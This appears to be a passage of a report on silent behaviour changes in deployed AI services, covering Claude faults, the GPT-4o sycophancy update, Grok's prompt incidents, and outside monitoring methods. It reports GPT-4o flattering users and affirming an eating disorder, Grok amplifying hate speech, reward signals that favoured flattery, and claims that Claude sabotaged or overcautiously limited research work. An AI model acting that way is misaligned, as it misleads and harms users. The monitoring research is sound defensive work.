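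How long a company needs to wait to detect a fault in a new release depends on what it measures. Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions a day and gives a new release to 1% of them. One session in twenty sits idle for more than an hour, and a fault in the release lowers the success rate of those sessions from 60% to 40%. The success rate across all sessions on the new release falls by 1 percentage point, and the service needs about 18,800 of those sessions, or 19 days, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it scores the idle sessions separately, it needs about 47 of them for the same chance, and it gets 50 a day.

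A one-week soak period would thus probably miss the fault in the overall average, although one day was enough to detect it in the affected group. That group is often hard to guess in advance, but it was not here, because the change applied only to sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bigger obstacle is that real sessions seldom have a clear pass or fail, so a company has to rely on signs such as complaints or edits that the user reverses. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first in 2025, so its new promise will help only to the extent that the company measures those groups better.

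### How far to believe the denials

In its first notice in August 2025, Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.1 had given degraded answers for 56.5 hours. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the notice worth recording in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Eight months later, he described the complaints about Claude Code as "grounded in real problems".

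In both years, Anthropic denied degrading Claude's responses on purpose. On 9 September 2025, when it had found two faults and was still looking for more, it wrote that it never intentionally degraded quality because of demand or other factors. Nothing in the 2025 record contradicts this. A routing error and a compiler fault look like accidents, and the company gave up some efficiency to fix the compiler fault.

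Anthropic's 2026 denial, that "we never intentionally degrade our models", is harder to accept, because in March the company had knowingly chosen a setting that was slightly less intelligent in its own tests. The denial is true only if "models" excludes the product around them, and that distinction doesn't help people who use the product all day.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) quotes the company as saying that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic's API had recently been available 98.95% of the time, below the 99.99% standard for cloud services. All three changes of 2026 were meant to reduce waiting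 times or token use, so saving computation was part of their purpose. A commenter quoted by InfoQ called the concern about waiting times "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. The published evidence does not show how much the company's own costs influenced the changes. Except in the case of the effort setting, it also does not show that Anthropic knowingly accepted a loss in quality.

The complaint about the company's communication is better founded. Nolan reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then later said some of the changes were for users' benefit. Several users said they felt "gaslit". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a consultancy, pointed out to LeadDev that the full explanation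 came about seven weeks after the first change.

Outside measurements from the period vary in value. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had moved from reading code before changing it towards changing it straight away, with less reasoning. The sessions were real work rather than a fixed set of tasks, so changes in the tasks could explain part of the shift. Still, the pattern fits lower effort and deleted reasoning well, and the data cover how the agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. Dave Kennedy, the head of a security firm, reported a 47% fall in code quality, but Nolan's article does not include the firm's method of calculation. The article also cites tests by the company Veracode, in which 52% of tasks done by Opus 4.7 contained a security flaw, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5.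 These figures compare different models, so they are not evidence that Claude Code declined in March.

InfoQ also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limit. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic announced the removal of one addition and the prompt may have had other lines to the same effect. The user got better results with a script written to counteract five bad habits at once. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the result doesn't show which of the five changes mattered. Other users found from detailed logs, the only place it was visible, that Claude Code passed some work to the cheaper model Haiku more often than they expected. Anthropic's account does not mention this, although passing work to Haiku would also change the served system without changing the main model.

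### After April 2026

Another fault occurred before the second postmortem was published. For almost ten hours on 22 and 23 April, some API requests for structured outputs, which hold a model to a given format, returned lower-quality answers. *Incident History*, a copy of Anthropic's status log, limits the problem to certain kinds of format. The fault again affected a small part of the traffic, this time in the API. It was much shorter than the routing error, which lasted thirty days, but the notice does not show whether a test on production systems or a customer found it.

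Not every notice about "degraded performance" concerns the quality of a model's answers. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, describes requests that failed with an error. The company deployed a fix six minutes after announcing that it was investigating. Anyone who counts status page incidents as evidence of drift therefore needs to read the full notices as well as their titles.

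In June Anthropic did deliberately restrict a model without telling its users. For the first two days after Fable 5's release, hidden measures limited its help with AI research. These included added prompts and steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity while it runs. *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the company apologised on 10 June and replaced the hidden limits with visible notices. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) covered the reversal the next day. Only disclosure can remedy deliberate restrictions, since soak periods and broader evaluations are meant to catch unintended effects. Anthropic has since said publicly that it holds Fable 5.2's ability to speed up AI development at the level of Opus 5.5.

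The episode hurt the company's credibility in late November, when developers accused Claude of secretly spoiling their machine-learning projects. Anthropic replied that it had never trained Claude to sabotage work and attributed some of the reports to excessive caution (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). Much of the evidence consisted of confessions that users had extracted by questioning the model. Drew Breunig, a company founder who defended Claude, objected that such questioning proves nothing. After Xinya Du, one of the critics, corrected an experiment he had run, the gap shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant, and the model turned out to have written about a quarter more code.

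## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Anthropic's six faults all arose without changes to the models' weights. In April 2025, however, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the training itself made the model praise users too much and agree with them too readily. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

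According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

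Some of the answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How user ratings can reward flattery

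After pre-training a chat model, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores the answers using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

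The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

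A signal can lose its influence without changing at all. Suppose the total reward for an answer y is a weighted average in which user ratings have a share w:

$$R(y)=(1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}}(y)+w\,r_{\text{users}}(y)$$

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If w, the weight on user feedback, is 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, and further training makes flattery more common. The order reverses when w passes about 0.43. Starting from 0.2, two changes that each added 0.15 to w would therefore look harmless when tested separately but reverse the order when combined. OpenAI tests many changes separately before combining them, and each part of the April update had looked beneficial by itself.

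OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. Testing it would mean training a copy of the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, and OpenAI published no such experiment. User ratings are a plausible main cause, but the evidence that memory contributed is weaker. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### What the release checks found

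OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, even on the sets that tested behaviour. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

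OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to cause harm. They also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Flattering a sincere user who wants approval for a bad decision is a different problem, and OpenAI doesn't mention any warning from these tests.

Expert testers also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

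In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. The users seemed to like the new model, but the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a reward signal in training. A model trained this way should get good ratings even if its answers are no better for users, so the result was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

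OpenAI then had to weigh good scores against a few testers' unease, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI does not say how often that happened. With a test for sycophancy, the company could have compared the update's score with the previous version's.

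### A shift in one direction

The change was behavioural drift, since the same message tended to get a more approving answer after the release than before it. Output variance would have produced answers that were too harsh as well as too kind, both before and after the release. OpenAI published no before-and-after rates, so the size of the shift is unknown. But the company had deliberately changed the weights, saw the problem appear with the new version, and brought back more balanced answers by restoring the old one.

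As with GPT-4 and the prime numbers, GPT-4o's behaviour had changed more than its capability. Its scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding gave OpenAI no reason to stop the release. The new system prompt on Sunday night also reduced much of the problem while the new weights were still running, so the model could give more balanced answers when instructed to.

A monitor can detect changes only in the behaviours it measures. Suppose the only test question is whether a customer can return an opened lamp after 45 days, and the shop's assistant correctly says no both before and after an update. Repeating that question would not reveal whether the assistant has become more likely to give in when the customer adds, "I'm sure I'm still within the limit." If it gives in on 10% of runs with this addition before the update and 30% after it, about 60 runs before and 60 after give an 80% chance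 of detecting the change.

Six weeks later, OpenAI did catch a different problem automatically. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 it withdrew an update to the model o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of answers, less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. The tools could detect this problem because they were already counting those flags.

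### Grok and its system prompt

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform X, drifted three times in 2025 because of its system prompt. In February an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users spotted the line because xAI let them read Grok's prompts, and that the company then removed it.

On 14 May, another change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to introduce stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and to publish its prompts on GitHub.

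The third incident began on 7 July, when a code update restored old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI disabled it after 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. xAI traced the behaviour to three instructions by ablation, the method Anthropic later adopted for Claude Code's prompt. One told Grok to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI found that the three instructions made Grok reinforce whatever views users had expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

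This resembles what happened to GPT-4o, although the cause here was a few sentences of text rather than new weights. When repairing a model, engineers can delete a line from a prompt and see the effect at once, but to learn what one reward signal did, they have to retrain the model without it.

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders identify changes to the prompt, but not other causes of changed behaviour. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden control. Different search results could also explain the change.

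### Rollback, pinned versions and notice

A provider can roll back quickly only if it has kept the previous version ready to run. Rolling back also removes an update's improvements. The April release was meant to improve GPT-4o's problem-solving in science and mathematics, and users lost that along with the flattery.

People using ChatGPT could not choose an earlier GPT-4o during those four days. Developers using the API could request a dated snapshot, such as the one from November 2024, or the name `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which followed the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI still offers a similar name, `chat-latest`, but its *Changelog* warns that the model behind it will change regularly and recommends other models for production use. Even a version number can be ambiguous. From August 2026, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex ran different releases under the same name, GPT-5.6 Sol.

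Pinning also preserves old faults. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding error that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A customer whose served system was completely frozen would have kept the error.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users who missed its warmth. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145, against 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April version of GPT-4o, so users who returned to GPT-4o were choosing a model that flattered them more than GPT-5 even after the rollback.

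That does not justify removing a model overnight. Willison relays the concern that people who rely on a model for life advice could experience its sudden removal as a loss. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which at ChatGPT's size could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a revolt among them, partly over the colder personality of its replacement. In May, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for one old model and 90 for another.

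OpenAI now promises API users at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get only two weeks. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that the dated GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January. OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but the announcement gives no reason. On OpenAI's community forum, a user complained in a thread title that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

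An operator can use the notice period to send the same saved questions, including some that invite flattery, to the old and new versions. Pinning a version is most useful for this because it lets the operator compare the two while both still run and choose when to switch.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

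OpenAI now announces small changes more precisely. The release note of 25 April 2025 said only that "subtle changes" would make GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations, whereas a note from March 2026 says that an update reduces teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". But the notes on small updates in early 2026 describe improvements and hardly mention limitations. OpenAI also can't announce changes it hasn't noticed. On 10 January 2026, while reducing the thinking time of two other settings, it accidentally reduced that of GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting too, and it did not restore it until 4 February.

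OpenAI also changed its training for GPT-5, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI measured these reductions itself and called them preliminary. Training on a score also makes it a weaker test, just as training on thumbs-up ratings made them a poor check on the April update.

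OpenAI has since broadened its release checks. In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, it added evaluations of mental health and emotional reliance to its safety review. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it also ran long conversations in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). These can expose problems that a single question misses.

An update in August 2026 tested the promise to block releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the update with earlier ones on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, but lists no separate test for sycophancy. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the June version to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model anyway because its experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate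 why the results differed.

The decision is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches on such indirect evidence even if user tests looked good. In its defence, the conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better on them than the May version, at 85.2%. OpenAI also disclosed the decline on the day of the release. But experiments with real users are poor at detecting rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly and an update doubles that rate, a company needs about 235,000 conversations on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI has enough users for that, but it did not say how large its experiment was.

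## Monitoring language model services from outside for silent changes

OpenAI and Anthropic traced faults in their services using server records and old versions that customers do not have. A customer can rerun a benchmark, but detecting a small decline that way can cost thousands of dollars. Since 2024, researchers have developed tests that cost cents. These tests detect any change in the answers, for better or worse, which is easier than detecting a decline.

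In the notation of the first section, the tester has one sample of answers from P_t(y | x) and another from P_t′(y | x), and has to decide whether the two distributions are equal. Output variance will make the samples differ even if the distributions are equal.

### Shuffling the dates

A *permutation test* estimates how often variance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. In the shop, 14 of the 20 answers in March offered cash, against 5 of 20 in June, a gap of nine. If nothing has changed, the dates on the answers are arbitrary labels. The tester therefore splits all 40 answers at random into two groups of 20, records the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. About 1% of the splits produce a gap of nine or more. This share is the p-value, and because it is below the usual 5% threshold, the tester concludes that the service has changed.

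Long answers need a different measure, because two batches sampled at temperature 1 may not contain the same text twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count partial matches instead. Their test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let A_PP be the average count for two answers from the first batch, A_QQ for two from the second, and A_PQ for one from each. The distance between the batches is then

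$$D=A_{PP}+A_{QQ}-2A_{PQ}$$

Words that are the same in every answer do not affect D. If the shop's answers differ only in "cash" or "credit", that word matches 58% of the time within March, 62.5% within June and 40% between the two, so D is 0.405. An unchanged service gives a D close to zero, and shuffling the answers between the two months shows how large D can get by chance.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical distortion in about three trials out of four. The distortions were watermarks and several kinds of *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. The test detected the mildest kind, which replaces 32-bit numbers with 16-bit ones, much less often.

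Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, each of which was one model offered by one provider. In the summer of 2024 they compared each endpoint with the Llama weights Meta had published, and 11 gave a different distribution of answers. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

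This audit compared providers with a reference, but the same test detects drift if both samples come from one provider on two dates. Each audit cost at most a dollar, but the cost adds up if one runs every hour. A monitor that runs once a month can miss a fault that lasts a week.

### Reading the probabilities instead of the answers

Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost of monitoring about a thousandfold with *log probability tracking*. It works on services that return the log probabilities of the most probable tokens, usually the top 5 to 20.

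1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for a single token of output, with its list of log probabilities.
2. Repeat this N times on each of the two dates.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, enter the lowest value in that list, since the missing value cannot be higher.
4. For each token, average the N values from each date.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens.
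6. Run a permutation test on the result.

Step 5 gives the statistic

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i-\bar a_i'\right|$$

Suppose a model answers "x" with either "Hello" or "It", and a tester takes three readings on each date.

| | "Hello" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| March readings | −0.30, −0.31, −0.32 | −1.35, −1.32, −1.30 |
| June readings | −0.35, −0.36, −0.37 | −1.22, −1.20, −1.17 |
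| Difference between averages | 0.05 | 0.13 |

S is the average of 0.05 and 0.13, or 0.09. There are 20 ways to split six readings into two labelled groups of three, and only the true split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S this large. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is not enough to conclude anything. With ten readings from each date and an equally clean separation, the p-value would be about 0.00001.

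In this example the probability of "Hello" fell from 0.73 to 0.70. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 2,500 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A tester who saw log probabilities would need only a handful of requests, because each reading gives the probability itself, apart from small rounding differences between batches. Chauvin and colleagues followed GPT-4.1's readings for two weeks and found that the readings fluctuated around steady averages.

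A one-letter prompt can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose because further training usually alters all of a model's weights, which affects its answers to other kinds of prompts too. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on computer code and could then detect the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts and found that the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about 1% better than "x".

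### Small changes made on purpose

The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods on changes of known size. It consists of 58 altered versions of a model, each made by training the model on 1 to 512 conversations, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mixed the test requests with other traffic to create realistic rounding noise.

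The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that a comparison of the original model with an altered one scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The algebra test compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice questions.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
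| Algebra test | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume one sample per prompt each hour. Each benchmark test compares two sets of ten samples, so collecting a full new set after a change takes ten hours. Collecting all ten every hour would multiply each cost by ten, but log probability tracking would still cost about $1.40 a year.

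The first two intervals overlap, so the overall scores do not show that log probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra test. Its advantage is clearer for the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of a thousandth of the weights, whereas the algebra test was reliable only once a sixteenth had been deleted, and Model Equality Testing only once half had been. Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary training.

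All three methods were poor at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and adds a small set of new weights. After one training step, LoRA had changed the smallest model about 3,000 times less than ordinary training had. Such a small change may not matter, but the benchmark did not test whether it affected the quality of answers.

### Four months of hourly checks

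Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 real endpoints from ten providers over more than four months in 2025, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years of observation. Testing each endpoint every hour at the 5% significance level would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no service had changed.

They therefore used a far stricter rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24 and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule excludes subtle changes.

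| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint-year. At that rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 0.3%, so they were probably more stable than average. Hyperbolic's and DeepSeek's endpoints also showed no changes, but they were observed too little for that to mean much. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights. Anyone can download those weights, but a customer cannot tell from them what a provider is running.

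The researchers had no independent record of what had changed. In June and July 2025, they wrote to some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so those two are unlikely to be due to chance. At least one change, on a Chutes endpoint, was probably trivial. The tokens got different names but kept the same probabilities, which suggests that only the tokenizer, the code that cuts text into tokens, had changed.

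### Inputs on the border between two answers

Most services do not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request (23%) returned them. Several of the same researchers therefore looked for a method that needs only the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most probable tokens are almost exactly tied.

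If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by d, the softmax formula gives it the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose the tokens tie, so that p is 0.5, and an update moves d from 0 to 0.01. At temperature 1, p rises to 0.5025, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 0.99995, so a prompt that used to get two answers equally often now almost always gets the same one.

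For a small shift Δ in the gap, the information in one answer depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, whose square is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{T^2}$$

When two tokens are tied, this ratio equals Δ²/(4T²) and grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads, p(1−p) shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero. An ordinary prompt at low temperature is therefore a very poor detector of an update, because it gets the same answer before and after.

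Exact ties between the most likely next tokens should be extremely rare, but models store numbers with limited precision and noise from batching shifts them slightly, so near-ties behave like ties. To find them, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three requests will produce both 75% of the time. The tester then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to set a reference, and only three times each at every later check.

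Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five prompts will do this by chance in only about one in a thousand checks. On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Log probability tracking still did slightly better where it was available.

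The search covered 131 low-priced endpoints, spanning 78 models and 34 providers. It found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000. Including models that had to reason before answering raised the figure to 78%. The search found none on the rest. On two of Amazon's endpoints, the API hid the reasoning and with it the first token. Many endpoints also behaved differently at a temperature of exactly 0 than just above it, perhaps because providers treat 0 as a special case.

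Border inputs depend on the serving software as well as on the model. An earlier search found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none on Amazon's after almost 15,000 requests. A server with batch-invariant kernels always gives the same answer to the same input at temperature 0, so repeating requests should not reveal any border inputs. On such a server, any difference in the text would be a sign that the service had changed.

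In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One is certain, because Together AI's public changelog records that on 29 January 2026 it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model, Ministral-3-14B. Two others affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, at about the time Together also redirected requests for that model. The other five have no outside confirmation.

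### Services that accept no temperature

Border inputs need a low temperature setting, which several of the newest closed models do not accept. A tester can instead ask these models questions with a few possible answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, even when asked to choose at random.

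Miao and colleagues asked five such questions 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from the official service. They applied this test to 16 models and examined four more closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For those four, the test correctly distinguished the claimed model from the other 15 more than 99.5% of the time, for less than five cents. Replacing one model with another is a much bigger change than one step of training, so these results provide little evidence about whether the test can detect subtle updates. To look for drift, a tester would store answers from a service and ask it the same questions again later.

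In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) test for drift directly by sending 800 short requests every few hours. Their monitor compares each new set of answers with a baseline and accumulates the evidence over time. In controlled trials, it detected new models, new serving software and quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

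Providers rarely confirm such changes, but after the monitor reported one at Parasail in December 2025, staff there confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved to a different hardware supplier. The model's weights may not have changed. With the model Kimi K2, the monitor reported a change at almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint in November 2025 and none at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra may have been sending requests to a shifting mix of machines, in which case the repeated alarms reflect differences between those machines rather than a series of updates.

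Providers' labels are no substitute for these tests. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 values of OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, the field meant to show when the backend changes, by sending an identical request under six model names from March to May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses. The pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different values, although Chauvin and colleagues had found no large change in that version between June and December 2025. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that most new fingerprints come with little change in the answers, and that a customer who treated each one as a warning would be investigating constantly.

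### What these monitors miss

A monitor sends only a few short requests, so it is poor at detecting faults that affect a small share of traffic. When Anthropic's routing error began, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. Even when the error peaked at 16% of requests, the average log probabilities would have moved by only 16% of the difference between the two kinds of server. For that shift to exceed the field study's threshold of 1.0, the servers' log probabilities would have had to differ by more than 6 per token, a factor of about 500 in probability.

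Miao and colleagues' method estimates how much of a service's traffic each of two models handles, provided the tester has stored answers from both. In simulations of an even mixture, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and under 2 points with 500. With errors of that size, a tester could detect a model that steadily handles 16% of traffic, but not one that handles 0.8%.

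Tests that send a short prompt and check only the first token of the answer miss faults that appear only in long sessions. For example, a one-letter prompt sent to the API could not have revealed the Claude Code fault that deleted earlier reasoning. These tests can also miss changes that affect only the length of an answer, since the first token may stay the same. Log probability tracking may also miss a fault in the sampling step if the service reports the probabilities from before that step.

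A provider can also interfere with the monitoring, deliberately or not. In September 2025 OpenAI began to refuse requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from the GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This raises the yearly cost of hourly log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still cheap. Deliberate evasion is a harder problem, because a dishonest provider could easily recognise the prompt "x" and answer it from the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could cause inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if discovered. But Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of test prompts can defeat a provider that has tuned its new system to them. They cite *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which found tests of outputs unreliable even against subtle substitutions. Alternatively, secure hardware could sign each answer together with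 a record of the software that produced it, but this needs the provider's cooperation.

### After an alarm

An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not why or whether the change did harm. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users changed the model's weights, so a test of first tokens would probably have detected it, but the alarm would have looked much like the one for the renamed tokens at Chutes.

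The size of the statistical difference doesn't reliably show how much a change matters either. Gao and colleagues compared the distance D between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming test. Distance explained only about 39% of the variation in those differences. Some pairs were far apart but scored equally badly, because programs can be wrong in many ways. Harmless settings can also have large effects. When Miao and colleagues added a long, neutral text to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, their test rejected it every time, although the model was the same.

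For these reasons an alarm should trigger a test on the customer's own tasks. The customer has to prepare this test in advance, since the old system may be gone by the time the alarm goes off. The shop would need to save a few hundred real questions with the assistant's answers, and send the same questions again after an alarm. The questions would need to include ones about opened lamps and late returns, and ones from customers who insist that they are right.

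Running the full test once as a baseline and again after each alarm is much cheaper than running it on a schedule. At the prices that MarginLab's developer estimated, 350 coding runs every week would cost $36,000 to $55,000 a year. The baseline and repeats would cost about $1,300 to $2,000 if alarms came as often as in the field study. The alarm also gives the customer a date, so they can make a single comparison between answers from before and after it instead of checking every day. A few scheduled tests are still worthwhile to catch faults that the monitor cannot detect, such as those in long sessions.

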